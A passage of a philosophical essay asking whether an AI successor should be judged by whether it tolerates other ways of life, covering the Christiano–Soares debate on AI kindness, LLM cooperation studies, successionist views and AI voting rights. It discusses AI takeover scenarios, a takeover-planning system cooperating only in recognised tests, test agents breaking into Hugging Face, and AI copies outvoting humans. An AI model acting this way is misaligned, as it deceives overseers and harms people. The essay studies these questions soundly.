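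| Neighbour | Keeps to its share | Passes | Could pass or fail |

The exterminator fails reciprocity of conduct whether it hates its victims or only wants their atoms. In unusual cases, it might still accept the principle of tolerance. Carlsmith imagines aliens who decide that humans are not "schmonscious" because human introspection lacks some feature that theirs has. Similarly, an AI could sincerely believe that all conscious beings deserve tolerance, conclude that humans are not conscious, and kill them all without guilt.

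A warden might give everyone on Earth a comfortable house, excellent medicine and complete safety, but shoot down any ship that tried to leave and wreck any laboratory that tried to create a new kind of mind. Someone who never wanted to travel might live happily under it for eighty years without noticing these restrictions. The warden still fails reciprocity of conduct, because it coerces the travellers and the scientists.

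Suppose instead that the AI finds a distant planet where only microbes live and takes it apart for metal. A civilisation might have evolved there in a billion years. The AI has prevented a way of life from arising, so it counts as intolerant under step 3, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to a mind that is free to prevent neighbours from ever existing. But reciprocity does not explain why this is wrong, because nobody on the planet could return the AI's tolerance. To condemn the AI, one has to value future civilisations for some other reason.

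In Carlsmith's story, the tycoon meets the condition because everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. Carlsmith also mentions a much bleaker possibility, in which all conscious beings eventually die, lose their property or lose out to competitors without anyone breaking the law. Similarly, a company could end a fishing town's way of life without threatening anybody, by buying every house and raising the rents until the fishermen leave.

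A tycoon that left nobody else enough to live on would fail reciprocity of conduct by Locke's standard for sects that claim to possess everything. But the condition does not specify how much is enough. As with the asteroid-eating AI, people would need a separate principle about fair shares, preferably agreed on before expansion to other galaxies begins.

A neighbour keeps to its share even when it could safely take more, but it might believe that other beings have no right to theirs and leave them alone because taking their land would be a nuisance. It would then fail only reciprocity of principle, like David Lewis's intolerant majority who never get around to evicting the bohemians. A tycoon that leaves everyone enough but thinks it owes them nothing also fails only reciprocity of principle. On the more defensible version of step 1, both have a claim to be left alone.

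An AI that holds back only because it fears retaliation would exterminate or confine others if that fear went away. Until then, it can behave just like an AI that tolerates others, so the successors that fail the condition are much easier to define than to identify.

A successor can fail the condition whether or not it is conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a superintelligence might not be conscious, but an unconscious one could kill just as many people. Consciousness matters more to what humans would owe a peaceful AI. Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating cooperative AI systems that are not conscious. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness will survive close scrutiny, and he thinks tolerance is partly meant to let different agents cooperate, which they can do without feeling anything.

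### Whether an AI would care even slightly about the weak

When Soares published his parable in 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the assumption that the AI would kill everyone. He thought an AI might care enough about humans not to use them for their atoms. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought society should try hard to avoid a takeover even if it killed nobody.

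Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving weaker agents what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs. We kill cows for our own benefit, but we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Because humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, he found it strange to be so sure that AI systems would be a million times less kind.

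Even a successor with very little kindness could give others a great deal. If each of the twenty billion reachable galaxies contains a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of those stars is still two billion.

Christiano argued that a mind with many messy, unrelated preferences would probably have at least one that was slightly kind. Training would hardly select against that preference, because acting on it would take almost no resources. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. An AI without the exact values its developers intended would not necessarily be cruel or indifferent, since humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it.

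According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky thought human kindness resulted from a series of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, for example, but were not clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they understood other people partly by empathising with them. On this view, perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, and almost no AI systems would be. Christiano replied that kindness looks more common if many things can cause it, because another kind of mind might lack some of these causes and have others. He accepted that such arguments could lower the probability of a kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

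He found one argument for pessimism more persuasive. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness were a disadvantage in training, developers might eventually train it away. But he saw no strong reason to assume that kindness would be a disadvantage.

Soares conceded that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way. His main objection was that an AI could care about weaker beings in many ways, most of which would do them little good. It might grant everybody's wishes literally, so that only people who worded their wishes very carefully would survive. He asked whether it would satisfy a baby's present desires forever or let the baby grow up. It might also find something close to human welfare that it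 liked better, and spend the resources on that instead.

He also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship before giving it whatever it asked for. Another participant, Oliver Habryka, suspected that the idea would stop making sense to an AI that thought about it hard enough. The AI might stop giving special weight to the minds that happened to exist and prefer better ones it could create, much as people stopped caring about the wishes of gods they no longer believed in.

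Christiano thought Soares was making kindness sound harder than it is, because if the creatures you are trying to help say they hate your plan, you can drop it or leave them alone. Soares was not sure whether he would put the chance that humans would simply end up dead above 90%. The exchange moved him slightly towards the idea that a randomly chosen misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, and he now put the chance of that at no less than one in a thousand.

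Both men were guessing about minds that nobody had built, but Christiano's argument against near certainty is stronger than Soares's argument for it. One species is a very small sample, but it is some evidence, and Soares had no comparable example of an intelligent mind without kindness. Soares's point about the many forms of caring is a better reason to expect a bad life under an AI than to expect death. Wanting to stay alive is one of the plainest human preferences, and an AI that cared at all about what people want would be unlikely to miss it.

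Even if Christiano is right, step 3 may still be true, because an AI could be kind to existing people without wanting to leave room for newcomers. It might give existing humans a trillionth of its resources, take everything else and allow no new way of life to develop. That would make it a warden, or at best a very greedy tycoon. One participant added that if a trace of kindness can arise by chance, so can a trace of pleasure in watching enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about humans that were bad for humans, and said he was arguing only against the idea that it would not care either way. He also summarised the case for accepting values that AI systems might develop, which the next section discusses.

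### Evidence from current models

Researchers can at least test existing language models on the games that theorists use to study reciprocity. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in the previous section. The prompt stated that the prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds, so the models could tell which round was the last. Overall cooperation in this game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

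The last round is a harmless, small-scale version of the situation in which an AI no longer has to fear retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for humans in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that these two models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but cannot rule out that they were not inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

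These results are a poor basis for predicting which company's AI would be safe to put in charge. The models were playing for points, and defecting gained them no power over anyone. A system planning a takeover would also have a reason to cooperate in any test it recognised. Cooperation also varied widely between models from the same company, falling from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Results that change this much between successive products are very weak evidence about how a system capable of running the world would behave.

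A model can cooperate often without reciprocating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that humans cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner but only 28.5% when their partners changed. Most of the models did not show a similar drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen's behaviour looks more like unconditional cooperation than tit-for-tat. That might be reassuring in a powerful AI, but a defector could easily exploit a population of such systems.

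Other models react strongly to what they remember. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds each model could see. In one game, played without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, but only 25% when it could see eighty. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time, regardless of how much it saw. A successor would remember far more than eighty rounds of dealings with humans, and we can't predict from these results how it would respond to that history.

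Greater intelligence does not reliably bring cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason cooperated less in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from what others contribute. Affonso found the opposite among Anthropic's models, where the cheaper ones cooperated about 40% of the time and the more capable ones about 70%. These studies give little support to the idea that a superintelligence would be tolerant simply because it is wise, or that intelligence would make it ruthless.

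Meta-tolerance appears in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), which asked 21 models to judge examples of people cooperating or refusing to cooperate. The models largely agreed about how to judge cooperation with someone of good reputation, but they disagreed, and were sometimes inconsistent, about cooperation with someone of bad reputation. The latter case resembles the question of how to treat a sheriff who tolerates a violent mob, on which the philosophers in this debate also disagree.

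Testing whether models would want a future with many ways of life is harder, and the nearest evidence concerns the range of their answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 21 models, answering in English, almost always expressed secular and individualistic values rather than traditional or security-minded ones. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers took the less favoured side. If billions of people relied on such models for advice, people might become more alike without anyone intending it. But narrow answers are not evidence of an intolerant aim, since a person who gives only secular advice may still be happy to have religious neighbours.

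AI agents have also crossed other people's boundaries outside such games. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a technical report OpenAI published the next month. The agents showed no sign of trying to erase anyone.

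## Objections from those who would welcome a successor

Sorting successors by how they would treat others assumes that nothing else about them matters more. Many people who welcome AI succession disagree. Some think the future should belong to the most capable minds, and others think humans have no right to decide whose values prevail, especially since humanity might not meet the standard it sets for its successors.

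### Progress and merit

Tolerance hardly appears in the best-known arguments for succession. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), in which successionists see AI as "our rightful heir", think AI systems could become our moral superiors, and would hand the world over to them even if humans went extinct. Calling AI a rightful heir implies that its claim to the world doesn't depend on whether humans tolerate it.

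Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page, at Musk's birthday party in 2015, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". If humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

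Musk opposed Page at the time, but in October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post as support for replacing humanity, though Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

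Other people expect a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks AI will rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome" but still much better than everyone dying.

In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will not stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

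Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but still wanted to influence what kind of succession happens. He said that a Russian who hated the tsar would have wanted to know what sort of change a revolutionary had in mind before joining him. Sutton allows that succession could turn out well or badly, and his conclusion covers humans who augment themselves as well as AI systems. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to be glad of it.

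The objection has to rely more on its appeal to merit, and Page's reported hope that the best minds will win depends on what "best" means. If the best minds are whichever ones win, any outcome would meet this standard, including one in which a dull but well-armed system destroyed several wiser ones. If "best" means something else, such as wisest or most creative, the best minds could lose, because wisdom and creativity don't guarantee victory in a conflict.

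Intelligence is only one of the qualities people might look for in a successor. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander also considers consciousness, art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that even a paperclip maximiser would want to study physics, because it would help it build better paperclip machines. Other pursuits, such as music, might not follow from every goal, so a brilliant successor could judge music poorly and never write any.

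If a successor really were better than humans in every way that anyone cares about, that would be a reason to give it important work and perhaps a great deal of power. But it would not follow that the successor could get rid of everyone else, just as an orchestra that finds a better first violinist may replace the current one but may not kill them.

Sutton's answer about holding the universe back also requires more than humans being inferior. Humans on one planet would occupy a negligible part of the universe, so they could hardly hold it back just by existing. They could if they controlled all of it and forbade other minds to flourish. But that would be a reason for humans to give up some control, which they could do without going extinct.

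Sutton's other views supply a further reply. In a 2025 lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". He warned that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and that central authorities may take too much power and abuse it. He wanted "a world in which AI sees that cooperation is the natural thing to do". In the abstract of a 2026 talk, he again recommended decentralised cooperation for both AI and people.

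An AI that ended every other way of life would be the most centralised authority in history and would have nobody left to cooperate with. Sutton directs his warning at human regulators, but he has no obvious reason to exempt an AI. He also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, because people want different things and will end up in conflict. An intolerant successor would insist on the future it wants and could enforce it.

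These remarks also suggest that the case for succession relies on openness more than those who raise the objection admit. Page's charge that Musk was a "specieist" is an appeal to fairness, and so is Sutton's complaint that humans feel entitled to the future because they were here first. Anyone who argues this way can hardly ignore how fairly the successor would treat others.

Someone who values intelligence alone can ignore the reciprocity condition, because she disagrees with its supporters about what is worth having. She may agree that nobody owes tolerance to a successor that would exterminate others and still welcome it, because she thinks a universe with more intelligence is better whatever happens to everybody else. This view seems to be rare. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who often hears such ideas from AI researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that the people who believe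 humans should get out of AI's way are few but very influential. Vox reported that even at an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor", Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, insisted that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing.

Torres thinks the word "successionism" obscures a much more common wish. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and so to replace biological humanity with transformed versions of themselves. The condition that a successor tolerate others applies to them too, because an uploaded person who took everyone else's land would be an intolerant successor even with human memories.

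### Values that change between generations

Robin Hanson has long argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Values have changed enormously over the centuries and would keep changing even without AI. Eventually, our biological descendants might seem as alien to us as any machine. Our ancestors would have hated much of what we believe, and we are glad they did not stop it, so perhaps we should show AI the same tolerance.

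Paul Christiano summarised a more careful version of this case, which he associated with Hanson and Sutton, in his 2023 exchange with Nate Soares. On this view, humans and AI systems will probably want different things, and humans would naturally prefer to have their own way. But humans should not do whatever it takes to get their way, and in particular should not try to keep AI systems as slaves for ever, because we would not want to be treated that way if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from earlier generations' openness to changes they disliked, even if they had little choice.

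Christiano added that talk of paperclips makes this case look weaker than it is, because a universe of identical paperclips sounds sterile, while an AI's aims might be as varied as the ones evolution gave us and merely baffling to humans. According to Christiano, Sutton agreed that it would be better, other things being equal, to hand over to digital copies of human minds than to AI systems, but objected to the alternative he expected, an attempt to keep AI systems in servitude.

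His opponents accept much of this. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky write on the If Anyone Builds It site that a civilisation locked for ever into the values of twenty-first-century humans would be "outright dystopian", and they ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago. They want humans or their descendants to live alongside strange new civilisations. So the disagreement is about how new values may replace old ones.

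A strict Calvinist farmer in 1700 would be appalled if he could see a descendant today who is an atheist and spends her Sundays playing dance music, but she has done him no harm. He lived out his life according to his own beliefs, and people who share them can still go to church. Most changes of this kind happened because people died of old age and their children thought differently, or because some people persuaded others. A successor that killed the farmer and burned down every church would also have changed the prevailing values, but hardly anyone would call this one generation giving way to the next.

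Our gladness about past changes is weaker evidence than it seems. The winners of almost any struggle are likely to be glad they won. If the Sweepers exterminated the Potters, Sweeper schoolchildren centuries later might be thankful that nobody had stopped the extermination. People can be glad of the world they inherited whether or not their ancestors had a right to take it.

Sutton suggested to Patel that humans might be like the Neanderthals. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors, though many people today have some Neanderthal DNA. Nobody knows exactly why they disappeared. If our ancestors hunted them down, we can be glad to be alive and still think the hunting was wrong and an odd precedent to recommend.

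The argument about reversed positions is stronger, but it also applies to the AI's makers. If aliens had created humans, we would not want them to keep us as slaves for ever, and we could reasonably ask for lives of our own. But that would not give us a right to kill them and take their planet. Someone who imagines being the AI has reason to object to permanent servitude, and she has just as much reason to object to extermination when she imagines being one of its makers.

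Patel drew a comparison with parents, who should not decide that their son will be president but may still teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on, and Patel thought not. But if nobody agrees, no single mind should settle the question for everyone, and reciprocity of conduct requires much less than agreement. For example, parents can accept that their children will join a strange religion and still object if the children burn down the village.

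This reply would not apply to a gentler succession. Suppose that over several centuries people prefer the company of AI systems to having children, and the last human dies peacefully in 2600, surrounded by AI friends who would have been happy for humanity to continue. Nobody has been attacked or stopped from living differently. The change would satisfy Sutton's condition that it be voluntary, and the AI systems would pass the test of conduct. People who still regretted the end of humanity would need an argument that did not depend on intolerance.

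### Whether humanity passes its own test

Humans have a poor record of tolerating others, which weakens their case against an intolerant successor. Factory farms raise and kill tens of billions of chickens every year. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within thirty years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. Canadian residential schools took Indigenous children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. If tolerance is owed only to those who tolerate others, an AI might conclude that it does not have to tolerate humans.

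A rule isn't false just because the people who state it break it. A burglar who tells his son that stealing is wrong is a hypocrite, but his son should still listen. The charge of hypocrisy does show that humans cannot require successors to tolerate others and exempt themselves, so the question is what this condition would require of humans.

Under the more defensible form of step 1, nobody has a claim to be left alone while attacking others. Suppose a powerful AI closed every factory farm and physically prevented anyone from reopening one. This would be second-order intolerance, like a sheriff arresting a mob. If chickens' interests count for enough, people who accept such arrests could not object to the closures on principle. They could still object if the AI did more than was needed to stop the harm, and killing the farmers, or everyone who had ever eaten chicken, would go far beyond that.

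Chickens satisfy reciprocity of conduct, which requires only that they leave other ways of life alone. Reciprocity of principle would exclude them, along with babies, because neither can promise anything or accept a principle.

Humanity is also not a single party that can forfeit its claims all at once. The child whose teacher beat her for speaking Cree did not destroy anybody's culture, and an AI that held her responsible for what other humans had done would be punishing her for her species. Likewise, if one AI system tried to seize power, humans would have grounds to stop it, but not to punish an unrelated system that had never harmed anyone.

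In Soares's parable, one engineer doubts that an AI would be obsessed with a single goal. A second replies that humans would seem obsessed too, to a mind that wanted only titanium cubes. We would fill galaxy after galaxy with civilisations of happy people having fun, without setting even one aside for cubes. That mind would see little difference between the civilisations, even though they would seem varied to us.

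If humans really did this, they would be at best greedy, and they could avoid it by giving up very little. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) observes that humans would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. The average number of galaxies is the same in both cases, so the preference suggests that extra galaxies matter less and less to us. If humans set aside 1% of the roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies for minds whose aims they found pointless, such as lovers of cubes, those minds would have 200 million galaxies and humans would hardly notice the difference.

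The most pressing part of the charge is how humans treat AI systems, because humans may have to face it before they reach another galaxy. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton warned that AI systems kept in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as our successors. He asked the Wall Street Journal's writer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

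Comparing AI systems to children is uncomfortable, but parents do have a lot of power over young children. They decide where a toddler goes, and they take away the scissors. This power is justified because the child cannot yet look after himself or be trusted with scissors, and because it is supposed to end when he grows up. Similar limits on an AI system that humans do not yet understand might be reasonable if it had some way to earn more freedom. Keeping a peaceful mind with moral standing under those limits for ever would be much harder to defend, as would an off button that destroyed it.

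Yudkowsky and Soares share some of Sutton's concern. They sympathise with readers who would feel betrayed if humans created machines that could think, feel and dream, and then enslaved them. Not building such minds for now would avoid the choice between enslaving them and surrendering to them, but it would not help any that already exist.

Joe Carlsmith thinks that such minds, if they are peaceful, should plausibly have some influence over the future, which goes further than leaving them alone. It seems right that beings whose interests count should have some say in the rules they have to live under. But a share of influence is hard to define for minds that can be copied. If a country with 60 million human voters gives one vote each to 3 million AI systems, the systems have just under 5% of the votes. If they then copy themselves until there are 180 million of them, they have 75% and can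 outvote the humans, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The country could give AI systems a fixed share of the votes, however many there were. This would remove the incentive to copy, but it might become unfair if the copies later lived separate lives and disagreed with each other. The country could instead limit copying, or give AI systems legal rights and a guaranteed hearing before giving them votes. None of these arrangements is obviously correct, but they all differ from letting AI systems change the arrangement whenever they like.

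TheZvi quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that leading AI executives were pushing back against the idea that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The executives described this view as common inside Anthropic, and critics called it a slippery slope to giving up free will. TheZvi suspects that the complaint came largely from OpenAI, a competitor. Whether or not the executives are right about Anthropic, the critics' worry is reasonable, because if humans could never take back the power they gave up, the AI systems' share might keep growing. But the critics would still need to explain why a peaceful mind that lived among us should have no say at all.

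### Whether the test hides a preference for human values

One objection is that people often call others intolerant when they mainly dislike them, and humans might do the same to AI. On this view, the tolerance condition looks neutral but relies on human ideas about what counts as a party, what belongs to it and when someone has interfered. Alexander, for example, would be more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. But a hive mind with no separate members might treat outsiders very well even if it had no use for tolerance internally.

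A preference for human values would rank an AI devoted to happiness above one devoted to paperclips. The tolerance condition can reverse that ranking, because the happiness AI might not tolerate others and the paperclip AI might.

Some bias could remain in the details. A hive mind might see no more reason to ask a human's permission before merging than we see to ask our own cells. It might sincerely regard the merger as a welcome, even though humans would call it an attack. But a person merged against her will loses the only life she has, whatever the hive mind believes. Her refusal is good evidence of where the boundary lies, and the hive mind can respect it without thinking like a human.

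Bostrom asks whether humans should set the standards at all. He thinks we are probably not alone, and he calls the most powerful beings in existence the "cosmic host". They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. They could have norms, as countries and clubs do, and he thinks we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms. Insisting that our own norms prevail no matter what might then be arrogant.

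He compares humanity to a passenger in a train's sleeping compartment who may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. He also compares us to a visitor, who should usually follow the rules of the house even when they seem odd. He argues that humans should therefore aim to build a superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen" instead of one that served only human interests. The host might even want us to build it, and would probably dislike delays that made it much more likely that we never would.

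An enthusiast for succession could take this as a criticism of people who would keep the future human, but it gives much less support to anyone who would welcome an intolerant successor. Bostrom's good citizens cooperate, respect the preferences and interests of others, and contribute to the community without asserting themselves too much. He says that the host may not want an antagonistic or quarrelsome superintelligence, but that a cooperative one could be a valuable trading partner. If the host has many members, its norms are likely to include some terms for living together, because without them its members would be constantly at risk from one another. A newcomer that seized everything within reach would violate those norms as well as ours.

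This reply depends on what the host is like, which nobody knows. Its powerful members might have agreed to respect one another and ignore the weak. Bostrom also considers that the host might consist mostly of AI systems whose makers failed to give them the intended values, and that such failures might usually produce the same goal. The host might then prefer that we fail in the same way, even if the resulting AI sought large amounts of resources. If failures led to several competing goals, the host would have reason to hope that we give our AI the values we intend.

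Even if we discovered norms that permitted extermination, Bostrom's comparisons would give us little reason to obey them. An open window makes a passenger lose some sleep, and the laws that Bostrom says immigrants may have reason to obey are ones they think are *mildly* harmful. Hardly anyone believes that a guest must follow house rules that require him to let the host kill his children. Bostrom also suggests that we might have reason to defer to the cosmic host because it would know more about morality than we do, but we have no message from it. The claim that wiser beings would approve of an intolerant successor is still a human guess, and it may reflect the guesser's own values as much as the condition reflects anyone else's.

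The cosmic host is not a reason to hurry either. Bostrom is less concerned about short pauses that end by themselves than about long ones that might become permanent. He thinks the host may prefer us to work out how to give AI the values we intend, as long as doing so does not make us much less likely ever to build a superintelligence and the result is friendly enough to the host.
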